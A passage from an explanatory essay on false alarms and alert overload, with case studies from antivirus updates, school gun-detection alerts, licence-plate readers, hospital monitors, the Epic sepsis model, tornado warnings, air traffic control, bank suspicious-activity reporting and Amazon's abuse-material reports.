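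The automatic response made the false alarm serious. McAfee's program quarantined the file, and the computers then restarted repeatedly or crashed, as Microsoft (2010) told its customers. Tom's Hardware's *McAfee Update is Shutting Down Windows XP PCs* gave an early estimate of at least 30,000 affected machines.

Quarantine is meant to be a cautious step because a user who disagrees can put the file back. But Windows needed this file, and the affected computers kept restarting, which made it hard to restore. McAfee removed the update from its download servers for corporate customers, which protected only the machines that had not yet installed it. For the rest, it issued a tool that suppressed the false detection and restored a copy of the file, as 6abc's *McAfee issues manual fix* explained. One administrator, commenting on the SANS Internet Storm Center's *McAfee DAT 5958 Update Issues*,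 reported losing the computers of almost all of 600 users and having to visit each machine to repair it.

The program's false-alarm rate that day may well have been tiny when measured over every file it scanned. But the same error occurred on every computer with the same version of Windows at about the same time. Spread over a year, 30,000 false alarms would come to 82 a day, which a large support operation could handle. The load formula gives an average, so its result is the same in both cases. It also counts a notice and a disabled computer as one action each, though deleting the notice can take a second and repairing the computer may take an hour or more.

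### The cancellation that one person missed

At Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, the alarm led to far fewer actions. A person checked it and corrected the mistake within two minutes, but armed police still came.

On the evening of 20 October 2025, the student Taki Allen was outside the school with friends after football practice, eating crisps. Omnilert, an AI system that searches the school's camera images for guns, sent an alert at 7:04 pm. Two school safety managers and a police liaison reviewed the alert and had cancelled it by 7:06, according to Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025). At 7:17 the principal reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct because it was after school hours. The first patrol arrived at 7:23, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon.

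Allen alleges that about eight police cars pulled up and that officers pointed guns at him, told him to kneel and handcuffed him. He gave this account to the local television station WMAR in *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*. He had earlier told The Baltimore Banner that the officers searched him and found only the crisp packet.

Maryland's Inspector General for Education investigated and concluded that the position and movement of Allen's hand, not the packet itself, had triggered the system. The investigators also found, The Baltimore Banner reported, that the alert went to fifteen people, five in the school system and ten in the county police. Trained safety staff were responsible for deciding whether it was real, while the principal and other staff were notified only for awareness. The principal opened a link in a text message and zoomed in on the image.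 A user doing that on a phone could miss the cancellation, which arrived as another text. The principal reported noticing the cancellation only after police said they had already cleared the school grounds.

The reviewers did their job, but the alert had gone to everyone before they looked at it, so safety depended on every recipient also noticing the later cancellation. The more recipients there are, the more likely it is that someone misses it. Suppose each has a 2% chance of overlooking a cancellation, independently of the others. With three recipients, the chance that at least one overlooks it is 1 − 0.98³, or about 6%. With fifteen, it is 1 − 0.98¹⁵, or about 26%. Most people who overlook a cancellation won't call the police, but the district had received thousands of Omnilert alerts since 2023, and fewer than 1% of them warranted telling the police, so there were many occasions for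 somebody to act on an alert that needed no action.

The alert also changed as people passed it on. It began as a software match awaiting review and reached the patrol officers as a report of an armed person. An officer who hears only that report has no reason to ask whether a reviewer has already rejected the match.

### Checking before anyone acts

Roseville's police check alerts earlier. A plate alert goes to a dispatcher, who compares the photograph with the plate on the hot list and asks the agency that listed the plate whether it still wants the vehicle. Officers then look for the car, and must confirm the plate by eye and read it back to the dispatcher before stopping anyone.

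The Roseville Police Department reviewed 1,427 alerts for stolen or felony vehicles and found that 1,011 of them, or 71%, were misreads, so the system's precision was at most 29%. By the department's own count, none of the misreads led to a stop or an arrest, but they took up dispatchers' time.

Flock disputes that Roseville is typical. It told reporters that its cameras read more than 96% of plate characters correctly in optimal conditions, and that Roseville used older hardware, mounted too high and too far from the road. Even at 96%, a camera would read all seven characters of a standard Californian plate correctly only about 75% of the time (0.96⁷), if errors were independent. Most misread plates cause no alert because they match nothing on a hot list. But wanted cars are rare, so the few misreads that match can still outnumber them.

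In Los Angeles the alert appears directly on the patrol car's computer, without the reason for the listing. In the audit's two months, officers confirmed 161 alerts as accurate plate matches and later found that the vehicles were not stolen. Alerts also led police to recover 337 stolen vehicles in that period, about two for every mistaken listing. 404 Media's *LAPD Regularly Pulled Over Innocent People* counts all 161 as people police pulled over. The audit gives no number of stops for that group and describes its records as incomplete, so 161 is better read as an upper limit on the wrongful stops in those records than as a count.

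Los Angeles policy also told officers to try to verify an alert before a stop, so Roseville's check alone doesn't explain the difference between the cities. Their errors were of different kinds. Roseville's software misread plates, which anyone can discover by looking at the photograph. In Los Angeles the software had read the plates correctly, so a second look would only have confirmed the match. The police department mostly blamed other agencies and owners for being slow to clear a plate after recovering the car. Roseville's call to the listing agency could catch that kind of error if the agency's own records are up to date. Roseville's figures don't show how often it does, because they count misreads and not outdated listings.

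A check can also fail through carelessness. In Aurora, Colorado, in 2020, police stopped a mother and her family, including a six-year-old girl, at gunpoint and made them lie face down on hot pavement. Their plate had matched that of a stolen motorcycle from Montana, so comparing the listing with the car would have revealed the error. The city paid a $1.9 million settlement in 2024, CBS News reported. The Institute for Justice (2026), a US civil-liberties law firm, found at least 27 cases since 2018 in which police stopped innocent motorists after plate-reader errors. It searched news reports and court records, so the count leaves out stops that nobody publicised or took to court.

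Careful checking is also slow. Roseville had 1,427 alerts in 2023 and 2024, or about two a day. If each check takes five minutes, Roseville needs about ten minutes a day, while Oakland, with 3,000 alerts a day, would need 250 hours. California doesn't require police to verify alerts as Roseville does, according to TechSpot's *One California town found Flock's license plate cameras were wrong* (2026). A department with Oakland's volume could not meet such a requirement without first cutting the number of alerts.

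Reviewers can save effort by checking only the steps that are hard to reverse. If Detector B's five actions include one call to the police, a reviewer can approve or stop that call and let the software send the other four notices. This leaves 108 decisions a day instead of 540. It only works if none of those four notices can lead to a police response indirectly, as the principal's notice did at Kenwood.

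### Merging duplicates

The US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children runs the CyberTipline, which receives reports of suspected child sexual abuse from online platforms. When an image or meme goes viral, it can lead to a separate report for every user who shares it. In 2024 the centre began letting large platforms bundle these reports. A bundle still contains every user and incident, but investigators receive a smaller set of reports about the viral event. As of early 2025, only Meta was using the feature.

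Reports fell from 36.2 million in 2023 to 20.5 million in 2024, but the 2024 reports covered 29.2 million incidents when the centre counted those inside the bundles. Souras (2025), the centre's chief legal officer, gave the report and incident counts to a congressional subcommittee in *Testimony of Yiota Souras*. Bundling therefore accounts for about 8.7 million of the 15.7 million drop. Platforms did not report the other 7 million incidents at all, and the centre's main explanation is that Facebook had begun to encrypt private messages and could no longer read them.

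Merging reports reduces their number but doesn't make them more accurate. Merging too many can also hide a serious case among trivial ones, or force an investigator to separate them again. In the same testimony, Souras complained that some platforms were sending information in bulk in a way that complicated and delayed investigations.

When a car is moving, a later alert repeats that police want it but adds its current location. The sensible design is to keep one open alert per plate and update the location, so officers have one item to deal with and still see the latest sighting.

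### Limiting the rate

A rate limit stops an automatic action after a set number of repetitions until a person approves more. For example, an antivirus company could let a new update quarantine a particular file on 100 computers and then pause. That limit might have kept McAfee's mistake to about a hundred disabled machines instead of tens of thousands.

The limit has to apply across the whole network. In the McAfee case, each computer raised one alarm about one file, so a per-machine limit would never have taken effect. A central system has to count the alarms, and the machines have to wait for its response before they act.

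When the alarm is right, waiting can do harm. A fast-spreading virus also sets off the same alarm on thousands of computers within hours, and pausing after the first hundred would leave the others exposed. Releasing updates in stages carries the same risk for the computers that receive them last. Exempting important files altogether is worse in one respect, because it can leave a common hiding place for malware unscanned. On the day of the McAfee update, one administrator commenting on the SANS Internet Storm Center page had set the program to skip one such file, svchost.exe, as a precaution, and asked whether that would work.

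### Making the cancellation follow the alarm

A cancellation can reach everyone only if the system has kept track of where the alarm went. Each alarm needs an identifier that stays with every copy, and each system that acts on a copy needs to check just before acting that the alarm is still valid. At Kenwood, the link in the principal's text would then have opened a page marked "cancelled". The Inspector General's recommendations would partly achieve this. They include reviewing how many people receive alerts and having staff use the Omnilert app instead of text messages, so that everyone sees an alert in the same format.

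Alert software can't correct an alarm that someone has passed on by phone. Once the school's officer had called the precinct, no update in Omnilert would have changed what the patrol officers had heard. The Inspector General similarly said that the school system loses control over alert notifications once police are involved. People who pass on an alarm would also have to pass on the cancellation, which requires knowing about it and remembering whom they told.

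Hot lists have the same problem over longer periods. A plate stays in California's state database until the agency that entered it removes it, and entries on the Los Angeles County sheriff's list have no automatic expiry date. If the person responsible forgets to remove an entry, every camera that checks the list keeps raising the alarm. Such an error can also lead to a stop in another state. *LAPD Regularly Pulled Over Innocent People* describes how police in Minnesota stopped journalist Joel Feder after a California department listed as stolen the plate of a car he was reviewing.

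If an entry has an expiry date, nobody has to remember to delete it. Entries that Los Angeles police add to their own list lapse after three days, and Roseville's manual entries lapse after 30. A shorter period clears mistaken listings sooner, but a car still missing on the fourth day also drops off the Los Angeles list unless an officer enters it again.

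## How false alarms make responders miss real cases

Recall counts a real case as caught as soon as the detector raises the alarm, even if nobody looks at it. Effective recall is the share of real cases that somebody actually handles. It can be much lower than recall because responders run out of time or have learned to ignore the alarms.

### When alarms outnumber checks

Suppose a detector raises *m* alarms a day and a team has time to check *c* of them. If the team picks alarms at random, each one has a *c* ÷ *m* chance of a check, or certainty if *c* is at least *m*. That chance is the same for real and false alarms, since the team can't tell them apart before checking. The detector raises an alarm on a share *r* of the real cases, so on average:

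effective recall = *r* × min(1, *c* ÷ *m*)

The service described earlier receives 10,000 cases a day, ten of them real, and its team can check 100. Detector A raises an alarm for every case, so its effective recall is 1 × 100 ÷ 10,000, or 1%. The team handles an average of 0.1 real cases a day, and none on about nine days in ten. Detector B has a recall of 80% and raises about 108 alarms a day, so its effective recall is 0.8 × 100 ÷ 108, or 74%. The team handles about 7.4 of the ten real cases.

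When the team has more alarms than it can check, a quicker way to get these figures is to multiply the number of checks by the detector's precision, which is the probability that each check finds a real case. The number of real cases handled is then 100 × 0.1% for Detector A and 100 × 7.4% for Detector B. Recall affects the result only through precision.

Making a detector less sensitive can therefore help an overloaded team handle more real cases. Suppose a higher threshold lowers Detector B's recall to 70% and its false-alarm rate to 0.5%. It would then raise about 57 alarms a day, seven of them real. The table shows how many of the ten real cases the team handles on average.

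| Checks a day | Detector A | Detector B | Detector B, higher threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.025 | 1.9 | 3.1 |
| 50 | 0.05 | 3.7 | 6.1 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 7.4 | 7.0 |
| 1,000 | 1.0 | 8.0 | 7.0 |
| 10,000 | 10.0 | 8.0 | 7.0 |

A team that can make 50 checks a day handles 6.1 real cases at the higher threshold and 3.7 at the original one. With 100 checks, the original threshold is slightly better, because the higher one leaves 43 checks unused. If precision rises with the threshold, as it usually does, the best setting for a team that checks alarms at random is the one that produces as many alarms as the team can check. Detector A does better than Detector B only if the team can check more than 8,000 of the 10,000 cases, and a team with that much capacity has little need for a detector.

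Saving unchecked alarms for the next day doesn't help, because just as many new ones arrive. If the team works through the alarms in order of arrival, Detector B's queue grows by about eight a day. After a year it holds about 2,900 alarms, and a new one waits 29 days. Detector A's queue grows by 9,900 a day, and after a year a new alarm waits 99 years. Even a 29-day wait amounts to a miss when the alarm is for an intruder in a computer network or a patient with an infection.

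The formula is also optimistic, because it assumes that the team recognises every real case it checks.

### Ranking the alarms

A team that knows which alarms are more likely to be real can check those first. The simplest method is to start with the highest scores. Detector B's 57 highest-scoring cases include seven real ones, as the higher threshold showed. A team with time for 57 checks would find seven real cases by starting from the top, but an average of only about 4.2 by picking at random from the 108 alarms.

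Ranking alarms by score reduces the damage that a low threshold does to effective recall. The team never reaches the low-scoring alarms at the bottom of the list, so its capacity acts as the threshold. Those alarms can still do harm if each one triggers an account lock or a police call before anyone checks it.

Detector A gives the same output for every case, so a team can't use it to rank cases. Adding labels doesn't help if every alarm gets the same one, such as "urgent". To rank the cases, the team would need outside information, such as who sent a message or how ill a patient looks, which it could have used without the detector.

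The result is different if the always-alarm policy comes from setting a good detector's threshold to zero and the team receives the detector's scores. The scores still contain information, so the team can use them to rank all 10,000 cases. If the system passes on only the alarms, the team doesn't get that information.

### Correct alarms can pile up too

The capacity formula depends on the total number of alarms, true or false, so even a detector with perfect precision overwhelms a team that can handle only a tenth of its alarms.

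AI models in 2026 found software flaws faster than people could check and fix them. Under Project Glasswing, the AI company Anthropic offers its models to security researchers and pays outside security firms to review what the models find. Anthropic (2026) counted 37,966 possible flaws in open-source software as of 2 November. The outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and judged 6,009 to be real, a precision of 94.2%. Anthropic had sent only 1,862 of the reviewed findings to maintainers, the people who look after each program, along with another 3,225 that the firms had not checked. Maintainers had fixed 629 of the flaws in these 5,087 reports, as far as Anthropic knew.

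An outside analyst counted fewer fixes than Anthropic did. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck went through Anthropic's public ledger of findings and counted 217 marked as fixed and 4,866 more that maintainers had received. The fixed share is about 4% by his count and 12% by Anthropic's. Anthropic counts every fix it knows maintainers have released, whether or not they replied to the report.

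Part of the gap is probably temporary, because patches take time and many of the reports were new. But in VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), Garrity also compared the ledger with its state on 8 September. In eight weeks, Anthropic's total had grown by 11,813 findings, the number marked as fixed had grown by 15, and duplicates had risen from 2 to 1,670. Garrity had warned that the longer a finding waits, the more likely somebody else is to report the same flaw. A duplicate may mean that the flaw is already fixed, but somebody still has to read the report to find out.

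Some of these alarms were also wrong. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports, confirmed six as low-severity flaws, and had yet to assess nine. This is only one project, and its reports came from a scanning service that leaves the checking to maintainers. Anthropic and the maintainers also apply different standards. Anthropic counts a bug as real even if the maintainer sees no reason to fix it, so a reviewer can call an alarm correct when the person who has to act on it considers it a waste of time.

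Anthropic says human review limits how fast it can report flaws, and it prioritizes those it considers critical or high in severity. Ranking flaws by likely harm gets the most important ones handled first, but the backlog still grows if flaws arrive faster than people can fix them.

### Experiments on unreliable alarms

Responders who have time to answer every alarm may still stop doing so if most are false. Hospital staff call this alarm fatigue, and psychologists often call it the cry-wolf effect.

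In *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger* (1995), Getty, Swets and colleagues gave volunteers a tracking task that needed steady attention and interrupted it with warnings. Bonuses and penalties encouraged both accurate tracking and fast responses to the warnings. The researchers varied the warnings' precision. People responded quickly when precision was high, but most responses were slow when it was low. At intermediate precision, responses fell into a fast group and a slow group.

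The slow responders weren't being careless. Getty and colleagues found that people's strategies were close to the best available under the experiment's payoffs. Answering a warning costs something, such as a worse score on the tracking task, and it brings a benefit only if the warning is real. A simple version of the choice is to answer when:

precision × cost of missing a real case > cost of answering

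By this rule, an alarm from Detector B is worth answering if missing a real case is more than about 13.5 times as bad as making a check. For Detector A, missing a case has to be more than 1,000 times as bad. A responder can ignore most alarms for good reasons and still miss the real ones among them. The harm from checking and the harm from missing a case may also fall on different people. A nurse who answers a false alarm loses time with other patients, while the patient whose real alarm goes unanswered may die.

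Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, studied how often people respond to alarms rather than how fast. About 90% of participants matched their response rate to the probability that an alarm was true. If 60% of alarms are true, such a person responds to about 60% of all alarms. The other 10% or so used an all-or-none strategy.

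Matching is a poor strategy when real and false alarms look alike. If 60% of alarms are true, someone who answers all of them is right 60% of the time, while someone who answers a random 60% is right only 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). Matching is hard to reconcile with the near-optimal behaviour that Getty and colleagues saw, though their participants' payoffs rewarded finding a good strategy.

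If responders match their response rate to the detector's precision, they answer real and false alarms at the same rate, so effective recall equals recall × precision. For Detector B that is 0.8 × 0.074, or about 6%, compared with 74% when lack of time is the only problem. People are unlikely to follow this rule exactly at such low precision, but disbelief could still make them miss far more real cases than lack of time does.

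False alarms and misses damage trust in different ways. Researchers distinguish compliance, which means acting when the alarm sounds, from reliance, which means getting on with other work while it is silent. In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) found that when people monitored a system with an automatic aid, false alarms reduced both compliance and reliance, while misses reduced only reliance. Other experiments have found that misses also reduce compliance a little. A detector that always raises the alarm makes reliance impossible because it is never silent.

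Ignoring false alarms can help people with the rest of their work. In Wickens and Colcombe's *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (2007), student pilots did a task similar to flying while a cockpit display warned them of nearby traffic. As the display gave more false alerts, the pilots complied with the alerts less and did better on the flying task, possibly because they stopped letting the alerts interrupt them. A supervisor who measured only the flying task would have thought the extra false alerts were an improvement.

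### Alarms in intensive care

Intensive-care monitors sound an alarm when a patient's heartbeat, breathing or blood pressure leaves a set range. *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew, Harris and colleagues, 2014) reports every alarm recorded over 31 days in five units at a San Francisco hospital. The monitors, which covered 77 beds and 461 patients, produced about 2.56 million alarms, most of them silent messages on a screen. The audible alarms numbered 381,560, an average of 187 per bed per day, or about one every eight minutes.

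Four nurse scientists judged 12,671 alarms for six kinds of abnormal heart rhythm and found that 88.8% were false. About two-thirds of the alarms for ventricular fibrillation, a form of cardiac arrest, were real, compared with only 3% of those for ventricular bradycardia, an abnormally slow rhythm.

Many of the correct alarms needed no action. The monitors raised 3,861 alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerous fast rhythm, and 502 of them were real. One patient accounted for 334 of those, and that patient's implanted device had quickly ended every episode. Of the other 168, only 12 were for episodes lasting 30 seconds or more, the point at which guidelines call for treatment. Those 12 episodes, in six patients, were all life-threatening. A nurse would have had to pick those 12 alarms out of 3,861 with the same name.

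The alarms were also very unevenly spread among patients. One patient set off 5,725 of the 12,671 rhythm alarms because some of the heart's electrical signals were too weak for the software to read. Another had a known irregular heartbeat and a pulse that hovered around the alarm limit of 130, which set off an average of 211 alarms an hour for six days. Raising that patient's limit to 150 and silencing the alarm for the known condition would have removed many of them. So a ward can sometimes greatly reduce its alarms by changing the settings for a few patients, without lowering recall for anybody else.

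Drew and colleagues counted alarms, not nurses' responses to them, but they describe a death at another hospital that the press reported in 2010. The patient's monitor gave several alarms for a low heart rate before the patient's heart stopped, and nobody working on the unit that day remembered hearing them. US government investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the death. The monitor had detected the problem, so its recall for this patient was perfect.

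*Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management* reports that intensive-care nurses dealt effectively with 38.9% of alarms, meaning they checked the alarm, interpreted the patient's signs and then treated the cause or told a doctor. Otherwise they silenced the alarm, ignored it, switched it off without investigating or responded late. After the researchers introduced a manual on managing alarms, the share dealt with effectively rose to 46.9%.

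These figures can't show how much of the problem was disbelief. About 60% of the alarms came during morning shifts, when nurses also have ward rounds, procedures and visitors to deal with. An unanswered alarm may mean that the nurse thought it was false or was busy with someone else. More staff would give nurses more time, but might do little if they no longer believe the alarms.

### The Epic sepsis model

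Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. The health-records company Epic Systems sells hospitals a program that scores every patient's risk of sepsis and alerts staff when the score is high. Hundreds of US hospitals had adopted the first version by 2021. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) reported an independent test of that version on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan in 2018 and 2019, of which 2,552 involved sepsis.

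The sepsis prediction model raised an alert in 6,971 hospital stays and missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases, giving it a recall of 33% and a false-alarm rate of about 17%. Its precision was 12%, so even if staff looked only at each patient's first alert, they had to evaluate eight patients to find one with sepsis, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

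Most of the correct alerts also gave doctors little new information. Only 183, about one in every 38 stays with an alert, concerned patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time. Precision counts an alert as correct if the patient has sepsis, so it overstates how useful these alerts were to a doctor who had already started treatment.

Epic had reported much better results. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said the company's analysis wasn't wrong but defined sepsis differently. Epic had relied on billing codes and dated the onset of sepsis from when doctors intervened. The Michigan team removed any scores that came after a doctor had acted.

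*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites tests of the first version elsewhere, with areas under the ROC curve ranging from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83. Epic released a second version in 2022. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still had the first.

*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) is the newest test of that second version and covers 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. With each system's threshold set for 60% recall, the second version's precision was 13% to 26%, compared with 7% to 14% for the first. The second version was better at every site and every threshold.

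The model still produces a lot of alerts. It recalculates each patient's score every 15 minutes, and a patient whose score stays high can set off repeated alerts. If every high score counted as an alert, staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each one followed by sepsis within 12 hours. Silencing a patient's repeat alerts for eight hours cut the number substantially, but precision stayed low.

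The 60% recall also leaves out patients who developed sepsis in the first hour and had no blood count available. The researchers excluded them because the model is unreliable in that hour without one. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at the University of Michigan, and counting them as misses would lower recall there from 60% to about 42%.

Neither test recorded whether doctors and nurses ignored the alerts. The tests show how much work the model creates and how little of that work leads to a patient with sepsis. These results are evidence of alarm fatigue only if we assume that people start to ignore alerts when many of them are false.

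### Tornado warnings

About three in four US tornado warnings are false alarms, though the share varies across the country. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), the economists Kevin Simmons and Dan Sutter used a regression to test whether tornadoes caused more casualties where that share was higher, and found that they did. Simmons told The Christian Science Monitor, in *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*, that a tornado is more likely to kill people in an area with more false alarms than average.

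By the time of that interview in 2017, forecasters had begun to require stronger evidence before issuing a warning. They raised fewer false alarms but also missed more tornadoes and gave people less time to take cover. Simmons saw merit in the change, because a warning helps only if people act on it.

However, when Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) surveyed 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States for *Cry Wolf Effect?*, they found that neither the share of false warnings in a person's county nor the number of warnings predicted whether that person took protective action. People had little idea of the true share of false warnings, and generally overestimated how accurate the warnings were. Those who believed that false alarms were common were, if anything, more likely to take shelter.

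The regression on casualties measures the outcome that matters most, but it may not have accounted for all the other ways regions differ besides their false alarms. The survey covered behaviour directly, but people's answers may not match what they do when the siren sounds. The finding that residents don't know their local false-alarm record weakens the cry-wolf explanation but doesn't rule it out, since a person can grow used to sirens without being able to estimate how many were false.

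### Why air traffic controllers kept responding

The clearest evidence against a cry-wolf effect comes from air traffic control. Controllers' software raises a conflict alert when two aircraft seem likely to come too close. In *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) studied radar records around 497 alerts at several US centres. They checked whether each alert was true, whether and how quickly an aircraft then changed course, and whether the aircraft came too close.

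Forty-seven percent of these alerts were false. Wickens and colleagues found that controllers at centres with more false alerts were no more likely to ignore true alerts or respond to them late. They should have been if false alerts had worn down their trust. The study also found no increase in aircraft coming too close. In many cases the controller had acted before the alert.

That last finding suggests an explanation. Controllers watch the aircraft on their own screens, so they can judge an alert at a glance and often don't need it. Answering takes them almost no effort, so under the rule for when to answer, even a doubtful alert is worth a look. A nurse in another patient's room has to stop work and walk over to find out whether an alarm is real. People in a tornado's path may not be able to see it, and taking shelter interrupts whatever they are doing.

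The alerts also had higher precision than the hospital alarms, at 53% compared with 11% for the heart-rhythm alarms and 12% for the first Epic model. Many of the false alerts may have involved aircraft that were fairly close together, which would make them seem reasonable to a controller. The differences between centres may have been too small to reveal an effect that would appear at much lower precision.

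Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008) give a less favourable estimate of accuracy at US centres in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*. They classed 62% of conflict alerts for aircraft en route as nuisances, along with 91% of warnings that an aircraft was too low. They based this partly on whether and when controllers responded, so they could have counted a real alert as a nuisance because a controller had ignored it. This makes their method a poor test of the cry-wolf effect.

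Some controllers work with far less accurate alerts than either team studied. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024) examined 315 conflict alerts issued over 11 months by a system covering West African airspace, and experts judged 313 of them false. A controller there could work for months without seeing a correct alert, so the steady responses at US centres are weak evidence of how that controller would react to one.

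## Why organisations report too much

The people who answer alarms rarely choose the threshold. The organisation that does can expect blame, and perhaps a fine or a lawsuit, if it misses a real case. When it raises a false alarm, somebody else usually does the checking, and the person wrongly flagged deals with the consequences. A very low threshold can therefore be the safest choice for the organisation, even if responders find fewer real cases.

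### Banks that cry wolf

US banks must watch for money laundering and file a "suspicious activity report" on any transfer that looks wrong. Investigators use these reports to decide whom to investigate. Some reports have been about honest customers, including the former presidential candidate Bob Dole. The government doesn't fine banks for reporting honest customers, but it does fine them for failing to report transfers they should have.

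The economist Előd Takáts (2006), in *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”*, built a mathematical model of how such fines can backfire. It has five steps:

1. A transfer is either honest or money laundering, and nobody knows which.
2. The bank chooses whether to pay for monitoring. If it does, it gets a high or a low signal, and a high one makes laundering more likely.
3. Once it has the signal, the bank chooses whether to pay the cost of filing a report.
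4. The government sees whether there is a report, but not the signal, and chooses how hard to investigate.
5. If investigators prove laundering and the bank filed no report, the government fines the bank.

Even after a low signal, the transfer might be laundering, so the bank takes a risk by staying silent. It files a report anyway if:

chance of laundering × chance that investigators discover it × fine > cost of filing

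Suppose 1% of transfers are laundering and the signal is right 90% of the time. Monitoring a transfer costs the bank $1 and filing a report costs $100. Investigators discover the truth about 74% of reported transfers and 1% of unreported ones. After a low signal, the chance of laundering is about 0.11%, so the bank's expected loss from not reporting is 0.0011 × 0.01 × the fine. If the fine is above about $8.9 million, this loss exceeds the $100 cost of a report, so the bank reports every transfer. If the fine is well below $131,000, monitoring costs the bank more than it saves, so the bank doesn't monitor and has nothing to report.

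| Fine | Transfers reported | Precision of the reports | Laundering prosecuted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well below $131,000 | none | no reports | 9% |
| $131,000 to $8.9 million | 10.8% | 8.3% | 67% |
| Above $8.9 million | all | 1% | 9% |

The government in this model investigates each transfer in proportion to the chance that it is laundering. When fines are in the middle range, the government can use the bank's reports to concentrate on about a tenth of transfers. If the bank reports everything or nothing, the government can't tell transfers apart and gives them all the same modest attention. Takáts calls the rise and fall in prosecutions as fines increase an "Information Laffer curve", after the curve on which raising a tax rate eventually lowers revenue. Very high fines are worse overall than no fines, because banks pay to monitor and report every transfer and the reports are useless.

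Takáts concludes that governments should lower fines that are too high. They could also charge banks a fee for each report, because every extra report makes the others less useful and banks don't otherwise pay for that. The money could go back to the industry as a whole, which would keep the incentive to report less without raising banks' total costs. A third proposal is a "safe harbor", a period in which banks with a good reporting record face no fines.

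The model also implies that fines should fall as money laundering becomes more harmful. A government that is more worried about laundering investigates more, so staying silent is already riskier for a bank. Raising the fine as well may lead the bank to report everything.

Takáts warned that cheaper reporting has a similar effect. If software cuts the cost of filing from $100 to $1 in the example above, the bank starts to report everything at a fine of about $89,000 instead of $8.9 million. If filing costs less than about 13 cents, no fine will produce selective reports, because any fine large enough to make the bank monitor transfers also makes it report all of them. A detector that files its own reports can easily cost that little per report.

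The American evidence fits the model loosely. FinCEN, the agency that receives the reports, levied $0.1 million in fines in 2002 and $35 million in 2004. Reports from banks grew by about 20,000 a year before 2001 and by about 45,000 a year afterwards. Prosecutions for money laundering peaked in 1999 and then declined. FinCEN complained that banks were filing reports to protect themselves, whether or not the transfer was suspicious. However, prosecutions began to fall before FinCEN levied its first fine, although other penalties had been rising since 1996. Prosecutors may also have had other priorities after the attacks of September 2001.

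Evidence from Italy points the other way. Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019), in *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks’ suspicious transaction reporting*, found that banks filed more reports after official inspections, and that the increase was not limited to low-quality reports. This is compatible with Takáts's model if Italian banks had been reporting too little, because in that model pressure improves reporting up to a point. Dalla Pellegrina, Di Maio and colleagues (2022), in *Are Bankers “Crying Wolf”?*, add that a system with fewer reporting errors may also deter fewer launderers. Before applying Takáts's advice, a regulator has to work out whether its banks report too much or too little, which it can't tell from the number of reports alone.

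### Amazon's million reports

The US law on child sexual abuse material also penalises only missing reports. A company that learns of such material on its service must report it to the CyberTipline of the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. Van Dort (2026), in *Closing the Reporting Gap*, puts the maximum fine for not reporting at $850,000 for the largest companies. The law doesn't require companies to search for the material.

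Before training its AI models on images and videos from the public web, Amazon used software to compare them with a database of known abuse material. In a letter of 22 April to Senator Chuck Grassley, Amazon (2026) said that it had found 1,098,047 possible matches in 2025, removed them all from the training data and reported them to the centre. People later reviewed the matches and confirmed only 4,376. Amazon retracted the other 1,093,671 reports, or 99.60%.

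precision = 4,376 ÷ 1,098,047 = about 0.40%

Amazon therefore sent about 250 false reports for every real one, even though its detector flagged only a tiny fraction of the items it scanned. Amazon scanned "billions" of items, and if that means at least two billion, the false-alarm rate was at most about 0.055%. Precision was low because abuse material was so rare in the data, with at most about two confirmed items per million scanned.

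Amazon told Bloomberg that it had intentionally used an "over-inclusive threshold" to avoid missing anything, according to The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material*. A low threshold makes sense for cleaning training data, because Amazon loses almost nothing by discarding a million harmless files out of billions, while a missed abusive file could end up in a model's training. But each match also triggered a report, and other people had to spend time on the false alarms. Amazon could have removed files at the low threshold and reported only those that a person had confirmed.

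Amazon already had people checking matches in Amazon Photos, its picture-storage service, which reported 21,437 images in 2025. A false report there could accuse one of Amazon's own customers, whereas nobody at Amazon has to answer to the owner of a picture from the web. That may be why the company was more careful with Photos, but checking was also easier because there were only about a fiftieth as many reports.

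The centre's main complaint was that it could do nothing with the reports. None of them gave a location or a suspect, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation* (2026). The Stanford researcher Riana Pfefferkorn, in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, relays the centre's account that they didn't include the file either. The 4,376 real reports were therefore as useless as the false ones, and the reporting channel's effective recall was probably zero, until 2026, when Amazon supplied the web addresses it had.

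Amazon defended itself in Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data* by saying it had warned the centre in 2024 that Amazon wouldn't have enough information for usable reports. It had also set up a separate channel so that these reports wouldn't dilute its others. The channel would have let the centre set them aside, which is better than mixing them with reports from Amazon Photos. But the centre told Pfefferkorn that it learned about the false positives only in January 2026.

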